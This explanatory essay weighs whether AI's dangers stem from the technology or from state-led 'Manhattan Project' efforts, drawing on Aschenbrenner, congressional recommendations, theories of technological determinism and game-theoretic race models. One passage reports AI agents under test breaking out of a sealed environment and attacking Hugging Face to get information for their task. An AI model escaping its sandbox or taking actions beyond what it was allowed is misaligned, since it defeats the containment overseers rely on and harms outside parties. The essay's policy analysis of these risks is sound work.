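# Does the destructive potential of AI come from the technology or from the project that builds it?

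## What is being asked, and who says what

Governments and researchers increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as militarily important. AI models can search software for flaws that let an intruder in, and specialists worry that they could help someone make a biological weapon. Analysts disagree about where this destructive potential comes from. Some hold what can be called the technology view, that dangerous abilities follow from general progress in AI and would appear no matter who builds it. Others hold the project view, that the decisions of the organisation building AI, above all a state seeking national advantage, shape how dangerous it becomes. The disagreement bears on whether the US Congress should fund an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb, as one of its advisory commissions has urged.

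### One system, many uses

Frontier models are the most capable AI models existing at a given time. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier AI largely by size, as models that took more computation to train than any before them and that may threaten national security. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, released four years earlier. Writing in September 2024, Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at 10 to 100 million dollars and projected a thousandfold rise within a decade if the trend held. Few companies can pay that much to build a frontier model. More people can use one, especially when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

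The developer trains such a model to continue enormous quantities of text and computer code, then trains it further on tasks with feedback. The model develops broad skills this way, rather than being programmed for one particular job, which is why a system that writes software can also attack it. To repair a flaw, the model has to read the code, work out what the program will do with an input its author never expected, and test the guess. An attacker has to do the same before exploiting the flaw.

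Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is an example of the overlap. According to The Cairo Review's June 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public and gave it to selected organisations responsible for critical software so they could find their own weak points. By early June, the press had reported that the US National Security Agency was using the same model to look for weak points in Chinese networks.

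A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause mass harm if someone used it that way, such as breaking into defended networks or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies keep their own lists of these capabilities. OpenAI's internal rules, for example, set thresholds for cyberattack, for biological and chemical weapons, and for AI that improves AI. Such thresholds are often vague. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) found that Anthropic had not yet specified which abilities would move a model into its next safety level, and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had named its tests but not the scores that would trigger a response.

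### Four questions

People who ask whether the danger comes from the technology or from the project may be asking whether the capability appears at all, when it appears, what form it takes, or what people do with it. All four are counterfactual questions, about what would have happened without a given project or decision.

Anthropic's Mythos is skilled at finding software flaws. If another developer with similar computing power would have reached the same skill without Anthropic, then the skill's appearance does not depend on the builder. Its timing still might, because a government that spends heavily could bring the skill forward by a year or two. That matters a good deal to the people who have to repair the world's software before attackers exploit it. Form covers everything about the system besides its raw skill: whether outsiders can download it, whether it works alone or needs experts,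 and whether its developer practised data filtering (removing material on a dangerous subject from the training text). Use covers who gets access and whom they use it against.

The technology view can be right about why a capability appears while the project view is right about how it is used. If every well-funded laboratory ended up with something like Mythos, one firm might give it to defenders, an intelligence agency might use it against a rival's networks, and another developer might post the parameters online for anyone to take. The capability would be the same in all three cases, but the damage would differ. So five developers reaching the same skill is evidence against the project view's claim about why capabilities appear, but not against its claim about use. Likewise, a government's misuse of a model does not show that the model depended on that government to exist.

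The answers partly depend on one another. A developer in a hurry has less time to choose a safe form of the technology. And if a capability were overwhelming enough, the technology view might explain even its use, because no state would dare forgo it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made that last argument in 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, within a few years because the computing power behind successive models keeps multiplying. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of those tasks, soon after because AGI systems would take over AI research. He argues that new weapons would then arrive so fast that a lead of months could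 decide a war.

He predicts that a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model helping a novice make a bioweapon or hacking a critical system unaided, will eventually convince officials in Washington that "like it or not, this technology will be an utterly decisive military technology". He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the state will take charge, the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

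Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but much of the chapter argues that the state *ought* to step in. He thinks a private company cannot stop Chinese intelligence from stealing its models, and that no chief executive should command what amounts to the strongest weapon in existence. He expects competing start-ups to skimp on safety, while a merged project with a clear lead could give up some of that lead to be more careful. He also thinks only a government can keep the technology from terrorists and hostile states.

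These reasons hold only if it matters who builds the AI. If a merged project can delay a training run for three months to check a doubtful system, and rival start-ups cannot, then the way the work is organised changes the danger. So Aschenbrenner takes the technology view on whether the capability appears and something close to the project view on what follows. He makes a similar distinction in the heading of his closing argument, where he calls the Project inevitable but adds that "whether it's good is not".

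### The Commission's recommendation

The idea reached Congress in November 2024, in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body. All twelve members approved the report, whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX Rating", the top priority in the system that moves defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

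The report defines AGI as systems that would match or beat people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which includes much of what is meant by superintelligence. A programme with that goal is a far larger undertaking than one that aims at the level of a skilled professional. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the report's chapter on technology, reasons that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour.

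Axios (2025) later asked two of the commissioners about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Michael Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. He addressed who holds the capability without answering the question of what form it takes and whether haste might produce a system that nobody controls.

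### The case that the project creates the danger

Opponents of a national project, meaning AI development that a state directs or concentrates for national advantage, say it would bring about much of what its advocates fear. They expect this to happen through a race, in which developers move faster or cut safety work because they fear a rival will get there first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes how such a race could unfold. Its two authors are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to end in human extinction. In their scenario, the United States announces something that looks like a weapons programme, and China joins the race in earnest or threatens to sabotage the American effort. The Americans then hurry and have less time to notice that a system has gone wrong. The race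 is for a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.

Barnett and Scher also rate each arrangement by risk. A US national project scores high for loss of control, war and a lasting bad political order, but low for misuse by outsiders, since one guarded project can keep its models from terrorists. Private development under light regulation scores high for loss of control and misuse, and middling for the other two. These ratings are their own judgements. They rate loss of control high in both cases, which implies that this risk comes from the technology, while the other three risks vary with who builds it.

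Belfield's ranking of private, national and US-led allied projects follows a similar pattern. He ranks the national project first for security against theft, but last for avoiding races, keeping the peace and resisting misuse by its own operators. He prefers the allied project, though he ranks it the least feasible.

Others worry about secrecy and concentrated power. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a classified military effort would feed public suspicion and could spark a militarised race that the United States might lose, given how fast China builds power stations. The physicist Max Tegmark, quoted by Common Dreams (2026), said, "An AGI race is a suicide race." Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman hold that the assumptions that motivate a national race also make it extremely dangerous. Forethought's *Should There Be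 Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it very unclear whether merging Western efforts would be good or bad, but tentatively guesses bad, because it would concentrate power. Aschenbrenner also worries about concentrated power but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the radical gamble is letting private chief executives wield military force, while courts, laws and a chain of command already check the state.

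### AI as a general input

One can also accept nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises, including that investment will keep growing, AGI will arrive and armies will need it, and still reject his forecast. Armies need electricity too, for every tank and missile, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it, and private firms produce and consume most of it. Much the same is true of steel, explosives, computing and the internet. States did not have to own these industries to benefit from them, because they could guard the last few steps of production and leave the rest open. A rival with plenty of electricity and jet engines still cannot build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since governments oversee almost the whole production chain. On this view, a state can draw military benefit from AI as a customer.

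Chessen and Martell reject the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" because they expect it to be a general-purpose technology whose rewards go to the country that spreads it most widely through its economy. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has objected to the nuclear comparison, arguing that people use his chips for video games, logistics and medical imaging.

The answer depends mainly on how much work it takes to get a military result from the raw model. If an army must add secret data, special tools and trained crews, the electricity comparison holds and the state can protect those additions. If the model does the job more or less as it comes, whoever steals it has the weapon. Aschenbrenner's own 2024 evidence favoured the first possibility. GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of a set of real programming problems, but 14 to 23 per cent once engineers had added software that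 let it work step by step.

Events since then have weakened the comparison, at least for computer attacks. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Gibbons recounts how AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a sealed environment in July got onto the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face for information that would help with their task. No armed force had built anything around the agents. For missiles and aircraft, the gap between model and weapon remains wide, but guarding the last steps helps only if a rival with the same model cannot work them out for itself.

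### What a national project could look like

Proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project" vary widely, and not all of them involve an isolated, secured site. Kuiken told Axios that in practice the Commission's programme would mean contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme also relied on contracts with industry. Such contracts mainly affect timing. The companies still own their models and, unless the contract says otherwise, decide on their release.

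Chessen and Martell want a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo that would fund safety research, energy, shared data, and applications in health and education. By their figures, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 per cent of US output a year, equivalent to some 100 billion dollars a year today, so the two models differ more in openness and purpose than in cost. Rick Stevens, an architect of the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission for AI in science, has compared the mission to both Apollo and the Manhattan Project, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (2026).

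A merger of the laboratories would go further. Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture of cloud providers, AI companies and government, with ties to the Pentagon like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Belfield's version for allied countries borrows from the F-35 fighter program, in which partner countries share costs and get access in tiers. He doubts that Washington would cut the companies out, because they are already willing to invest tens of billions of dollars of their own money.

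Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government could reach much the same result without buying anything. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. A president who used it to reserve the computing power needed for frontier training could in effect ban such training outside the government's project. There is disagreement over whether the courts and Congress would allow that.

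Full state control is the most extreme option, and some people support it for reasons quite unlike Aschenbrenner's. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants it out of the hands of oligarchs. A state can also take partial ownership. The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and has since considered one in OpenAI, which the Council on Foreign Relations discusses in *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

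The Cairo Review essay treats government control of AI companies as a continuum. Governments first demand information, then set conditions on release, then draw the laboratories into classified work, and seize a company only if those measures fail or there is a crisis. China starts from a stronger position because it can steer private firms through licences, procurement and the allocation of computing power without owning them. The United States is still near the beginning. In December 2026, within the years Aschenbrenner gave for his Project, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* described an agreement between the White House and six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027.

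## Would someone else have built it? Arguments about technology and choice

Aschenbrenner calls his Project inevitable, and the commissioners who want a national AGI programme argue for it by warning that a rival could build AGI first. Both assume that somebody will build it. Scholars of technology have debated that assumption for a century, using mills, telephones and atomic bombs as evidence, and some versions of it are much stronger than others.

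### The order in which inventions come

Technological determinism is the view that technology advances by its own logic and society must adjust to it. The economist Robert Heilbroner defended a cautious form of this view in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967). He argued that societies seeking productive technology develop it in roughly the same order, with the steam mill after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he pointed out that inventors often reach the same result at about the same time. He also argued that most advances are small steps from what already exists, which is why nobody tried to draw power from the atom in 1700. Finally, he argued that scientists can often predict the general abilities of technology decades ahead, even if they can't name the machines.

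Heilbroner traced this order to limits on what people understood and what their workshops could make. Hero of Alexandria described a toy steam engine in antiquity, but a profitable engine needed large iron cylinders cast with reasonable accuracy, and even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to fit the piston to the cylinder. Heilbroner thought this made his thesis plausible but did not prove it.

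Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that progress in AI depended on cheap computing power. Researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce error, long before computing was cheap enough to make the method very useful. Once it was, any doctoral student could experiment, so someone would probably have found the breakthroughs before long. Dafoe concludes that such a discovery has a window of time that individuals can do little to change.

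The argument that someone else would have built it is persuasive for ideas but less so for frontier models. A student can test an idea on a cheap chip, but a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars needs a backer who wants the result.

Heilbroner himself left room for choice. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but didn't catch on in either country because they lacked government interest or a market. They succeeded in the United States largely because the government supported them and labour was expensive. He concluded that the general level of technology may follow its own path, while the areas where it is applied reflect what a society rewards. He also tied determinism to a particular period, in which markets and science drive technical change and public control over it is still rudimentary. On his account, determinism would become less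 true if governments gained more control.

### Inventions that arrive twice

Simultaneous invention is the evidence people cite most often for inevitability. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at around the same time. It concludes that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any single inventor. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* includes the familiar cases of the telephone, which Alexander Graham Bell brought to the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray did, and the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each invented in the 1930s.

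The sociologist Robert Merton went further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, made independently by more than one person, and that the exceptions need explaining (1961, quoted in the blog *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his findings unpublished, and other scientists made them again without knowing of his work. Merton (1963) also observed that scientists, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had each repeatedly pointed out this pattern, so the discovery of multiple discovery is itself a multiple. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton went back to the 1922 list and found the inventors close to interchangeable.

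But a list like this can't include the inventions that nobody made. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 how much this could matter, using a model in which 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples. About 368 apples go untouched, 368 are grabbed by one picker, and 264 are grabbed by two or more. Merton's collection of multiples divides into doubles, triples and so on in much the same proportions as the apples grabbed by two, three or more pickers. So even if simultaneous discoveries were common, over a third of the discoveries that were possible at a given time could still go unmade.

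If inventions are like apples on a tree, and each person searching picks one at random, then three pickers for every apple leave 5 per cent of the apples unpicked. In this model, whether an invention is inevitable depends on how many people are searching. Few people are searching in frontier AI, and investors and governments decide how many.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a capability will appear but weak evidence about the form it will take. Heilbroner cites the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan's count of 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Gilfillan took these clusters as evidence that inventions have causes beyond the inventor, and he was probably right. But they also show that a society can be nearly certain to develop flight and still have a choice between airships and jets.

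### Bostrom's conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general version of the thesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and called it the technological completion conjecture. He proposes that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as research does not effectively stop.

The conjecture is about basic capabilities, such as the ability to destroy a city. It doesn't specify which device will provide them, when, or who will build it. It applies only if technological development continues, so a war or collapse that ended research everywhere would not refute it. A permanent ban on one dangerous technology would refute it if the rest of science continued.

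The conjecture would be false if some physically possible capability stayed too hard to reach however long people tried, or if people kept choosing not to build it. But at any given moment a believer can reply that the capability just hasn't been built yet, so the conjecture can't settle a dispute about the next five years.

Bostrom argues that even if every capability arrives eventually, people can still affect the order, so he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and hastening protective ones. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. Dafoe considers the idea very important and thinks the whole field of AGI safety rests on it. But he doubts that it can work often, because someone has to see two viable paths before the market does and then predict where each one leads.

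### Competition forces the door

None of this explains why people would adopt a technology they dislike. Dafoe's 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*, offers a mechanism. Critics of determinism had objected that technology is an abstraction with no will of its own, and that close study of any invention finds only people making decisions. Dafoe accepts the second point but thinks it misses what happens at a larger scale.

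Dafoe's argument starts from a group that is free to ignore a new technology. If another group adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war, that group can outcompete or threaten its neighbours, who must then adopt the technology too or lose land, trade and resources to those who did. After enough rounds of this, most of the surviving societies are adopters, even if nobody wanted the way of life that came with the technology. Critics used to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe answers that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

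This mechanism usually works without anyone losing a war, because leaders look ahead. Governments try to work out which weaknesses a rival would exploit and correct them in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing aeroplanes. Looking ahead makes the mechanism faster, but also dependent on what leaders believe about their rivals, and they can be wrong.

Dafoe's main example is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, the state gathered its gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how far firearms vanished, but the country certainly stopped keeping up with European arms. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and handed over white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to stop. He promised to return with more ships.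 Within about 15 years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set out to learn all of the West's industrial techniques.

Japan's case supports the mechanism but also shows how loose it can be, since Japan's choice held for two centuries, helped by the sea around it. In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram gave an earlier, probabilistic form of the argument, in which a higher level of technology raises the chance that a state or culture survives. This claim covers many societies over long periods, so a government can't use it to predict whether its rival will have a particular system by next summer.

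Competition between states is a race, or becomes one when they fear each other enough to hurry. On Dafoe's account, this race makes the technology inevitable. People who hold the technology view say that rivals will build dangerous AI whatever one country does. If Dafoe is right, the rivals will do so because they fear each other. People who hold the project view object that a national project increases this fear. Both sides describe the same process, but they disagree about whether a government can slow it down.

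Dafoe gives some reason to think it varies. He notes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though fear of falling behind an adversary still influences domestic politics. He also places another test above war and trade, that of whether a society can live within its environment. A society can win every contest with its neighbours and still destroy the conditions it depends on. If Barnett and Scher are right that a rushed superintelligence would escape control, competition would have led the country that won the race to fail a test of this sort.

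### Politics in the design

Even if rivals push one another into adopting a technology, its builder may still decide what form it takes. The political theorist Langdon Winner took up this question in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", published in the *Modern Technology* issue of *Daedalus* (1980), where he described two ways a technology can carry a political arrangement.

Sometimes the designer builds the harm into the technology. Winner's best-known example is Robert Moses, the New York planner, who supposedly built the bridges over his parkways too low for buses and so kept people without cars, many of them Black, away from the beaches. Dafoe calls the story alleged. Whatever Moses intended, a low bridge still keeps buses out long after its designer has died.

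In other cases the technology requires a certain kind of organisation, whoever owns it. Winner's example is the atomic bomb, which he thought needed a rigid, centralised chain of command because anything else would be too dangerous. He also thought nuclear power would favour more authoritarian politics than solar power, because nuclear plants need central control and guards.

The example of the bridges supports the project view, because a builder's decision continues to have effects after the builder is gone. The example of the bomb supports Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would have to be under a military chain of command whatever anyone preferred. AI resembles both. The cost of training concentrates power in a few organisations, but a developer that publishes its model's parameters gives some of that power away. That is a political decision the makers of the bomb never faced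 in the same form, and the developer can't reverse it.

Such early choices can be hard to reverse, as Americans found after building their suburbs around the car. Historians call this technological momentum. Dafoe suspects that scholars overstate it. He thinks societies usually took the path with the better balance of benefits and drawbacks, and that heavy early investment in a different path would often have made little difference.

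### Skills that die with their owners

Most arguments for inevitability depend on the assumption that knowledge, once gained, is never lost. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) dispute this even for nuclear weapons. They separate explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which exists in the skills of experienced people. Most of us can ride a bicycle but could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. If weapon design depends on this kind of skill, and a generation of designers retires without successors, then the world has, in a qualified sense, uninvented the weapon, because anyone who wanted to build it again would have to redo much of the inventing.

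Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* begins at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought the design work would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. Copying the bomb was also difficult. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it, and Stalin gave the project the highest priority. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had, partly because they had to produce plutonium in a devastated country. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

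Researchers interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer simulations did not replace judgement, and the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers left.

MacKenzie also sets out the study's limits in *Knowing Machines*, which includes a version of it as a chapter. Later builders know that a bomb can be made and roughly how hard it is. They can pick up some of the skill from civilian nuclear power or ordinary munitions, and there may be simpler ways to make a crude bomb that works. An American experiment in the 1960s supports this last point. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory picked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design but did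 not have to build the bomb, the step that requires most of the tacit skill.

Someone else would therefore have needed more time and money to build the technology than the argument suggests, even with stolen plans. A project discovers facts, but it also trains the people who can build the next version, and their skill begins to fade when a government closes the project. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament becomes hard to reverse only when a state dismantles the whole system, including its institutions and skills as well as its warheads.

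The argument applies only partly to AI. Running a very large training job takes practical judgement, and a laboratory that lost its experienced people would probably struggle for a while. But training produces a file, and anyone who copies it gets the finished skill without an apprenticeship. MacKenzie regarded tacit knowledge as a major barrier to artificial intelligence, because programmers could not write down what experts knew. Neural networks got round much of that barrier by learning practical skills from examples, and people can store and copy those skills perfectly. Ending an AI project might therefore erode the ability to train new models, but it would not remove copies of old ones.

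### "If we don't, someone else will"

People who work on weapons have long argued that if they refuse, somebody else will do the job just as well, so their refusal would change nothing and they do no wrong by taking part. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which opens with a scientist taking a job in chemical and biological warfare.

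Glover noticed that people treat two excuses as one. One is that my own share of the harm is too small to count. He countered this by imagining a hundred bandits who come upon a hundred villagers at lunch. If each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl of beans, he has plainly done wrong. If each instead takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager can detect any one bandit's theft, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Several laboratories that each tell themselves their own contribution to a race is marginal are in the same position as the bandits.

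Glover took the other excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, more seriously. If a substitute would do exactly the same thing, a person who cares only about outcomes has little reason to refuse, apart from the effect on their own character and the example they set. He was wary of refusing merely to keep one's hands clean.

Bernard Williams sharpened the problem in 1973 with the example of George, a chemist who opposes biological weapons and learns that if he turns down a job making them, a keener man will take it. If only outcomes matter, George ought to take the job. Williams thought this ignored something important about George's integrity. Kuiken applies the same reasoning to countries when he defends the Commission's programme by saying he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government.

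So a good deal depends on whether someone else would build the technology. The general arguments support much less than people use them to claim. Heilbroner, Merton and Bostrom support only the claim that *someone* will *eventually* get a given capability. A government that hurries because "they will do it anyway" needs to know that a particular rival can build the technology, would do so while a lead still matters, would build it in a comparably dangerous form, and would continue even if nobody were racing against it.

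Suppose each of those four conditions is 80 per cent likely. If they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be 41 per cent. They are probably linked, since a determined rival is likely to meet several at once, so the chance would be higher, though never above 80 per cent. That may still be enough to justify a project. But making that case requires evidence about the rival, such as its spending and how closely its models follow the leader's. A historical list of double inventions can't provide that evidence, and some states that could have built the bomb never did.

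Refusing to build can also be worthwhile even when someone else is certain to build it, because the delay gives defenders more time.

### How the belief makes itself true

The fourth condition, that the rival would carry on regardless, is the hardest to check, because acting on the belief can make it come true. Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a sound bank fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Barnett and Scher's scenario, in which an American programme draws China into the race, would work the same way. Each government would see its belief about the other confirmed, and neither could find out what would have happened if it had waited.

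Dafoe counts Moore's law, the exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, among the regularities that individual will can't explain. But for years the chip industry published a common roadmap, so each firm could see what its suppliers and competitors expected and when, and firms invested to meet it. Although the trend had to be physically possible, it was regular partly because firms planned for it.

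Some scholars object to the language of inevitability. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as an obstacle to democratic control, since citizens don't debate what they think they can't change. Critics of the AI companies say much the same about AGI. Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what people can change doesn't help them, because they'll spend their effort on structural pressures that remain just as strong. He has a point, but it applies best to pressures that exist whatever people believe, and part of the pressure to build AGI is the belief that it is inevitable.

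Believing that a technology is dangerous can also make it safer. MacKenzie counted about 1,100 accidental deaths related to computers worldwide up to the end of 1992, plus or minus 1,000. He was puzzled that software errors accounted for only 30 of them, since software had so many errors. He thought that engineers expected computers to be dangerous, so they were slow to let computers control anything critical to safety and added mechanical interlocks and backup systems in case the software failed. He called this a "self-negating prophecy" and warned that it would stop working if people came to trust the machines.

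## Mathematical models and simulation games of a race

Researchers can't run the race to AGI both with and without a national project, so they study what a project would change using mathematical models and tabletop games, where they can alter one factor and see what happens. These exercises can't show how a real government would behave, but they do show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. In this debate, the conclusions depend almost entirely on a few assumptions.

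### Teams that can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

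A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model excludes enmity above 1, at which a team would consider a rival's success worse than a disaster.

The last quantity, μ, sets the range of capability, since each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by neglecting safety. When μ is small, a reckless team can easily overtake a more capable one.

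Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this close to the real situation in 2013, when laboratories knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. All the teams then choose the same s, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is s·e, and the expected gain from cutting the corner is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε. That cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

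s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(n·e)

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Safety can't go above 1, so if μ is at least n·e, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(n·e).

The formula accommodates both the technology view and the project view. Armstrong and his co-authors think the technology largely determines μ, and that people can at most steer research towards approaches in which cutting corners gives a team no advantage. The number of teams and the enmity between them depend on how people organise the work. But the model also assumes that a team taking full precautions is certain to succeed. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe at any speed, as Barnett and Scher fear, then some of the danger comes from the technology whatever the teams do, and the formula omits that danger.

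### Five firms or two national projects

If μ is 1 and five competing firms each have an enmity of 0.4, so that each values a rival's success at 0.6, then n·e is 2, equilibrium safety is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If two governments then absorb the firms into two national projects, and each government considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1, n·e is still 2, and the chance of disaster is still 50 per cent. The increase in enmity offsets the reduction from five competitors to two.

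If enmity had stayed at 0.4 after the merger, n·e would have been 0.8 and both projects would have taken full precautions. At an enmity of 0.7, the risk would have been about 29 per cent. So the merger makes the race safer unless it multiplies enmity by two and a half or more. Nobody has measured enmity on this scale, and these figures are only illustrative, but they help distinguish two arguments that people often confuse. Aschenbrenner's case for merging the laboratories is mostly about the number of teams, and his opponents' case is mostly about enmity.

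The answer also changes with what the teams know. If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, weak teams gamble and strong ones are more careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(n·e − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the leader looks only at its lead over the second team. When that lead is Δ, the leader chooses Δ/e, again up to 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by taking more risk. A leader with a tiny lead takes almost no precautions. For the same example, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

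| What the teams know | Five firms, enmity 0.4 | Two national projects, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 50% |
| Their own capability only | 68% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 60% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, which surprised its authors. When everyone's capability is public, the five firms are also safer than the two governments. A lead of 0.4 is enough for a firm to take full precautions, while a government with an enmity of 1 would need a lead of 1, the largest possible.

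Real developers publish test scores, and real governments spy on each other, so the bottom row is probably the most realistic. It doesn't follow that secrecy is good. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which helps lower enmity. The teams in the model choose once and can't make agreements, so studying whether two governments could agree to slow down would take a different kind of model.

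### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. People who favour racing to AGI often describe the race this way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lays out their view as a prisoner's dilemma and rejects it, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

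Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, built a model at the research organisation RAND that can produce either result. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects precautions, and exactly one of them gets AGI. The winner receives a benefit, A, and the loser receives a smaller benefit, B. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If they choose the same pace, their chances are equal. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

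Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries are careful, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 76 minus c, a gain of 16 minus c. In general, the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If c is 10, accelerating alone yields 66, so both countries accelerate and each ends up with 50, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, accelerating alone yields only 51, and a country that trusts its rival does better to stay careful. If the rival accelerates, though, the country still does better to accelerate too, because it gets 35 instead of 19. This is a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma. It is stable for both countries to stay careful or for both to accelerate, and which one happens depends on what each expects the other to do.

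In this model, a country should stay careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 16/c. This threshold falls from 64 per cent when c is 25 to 16 per cent when c is 100.

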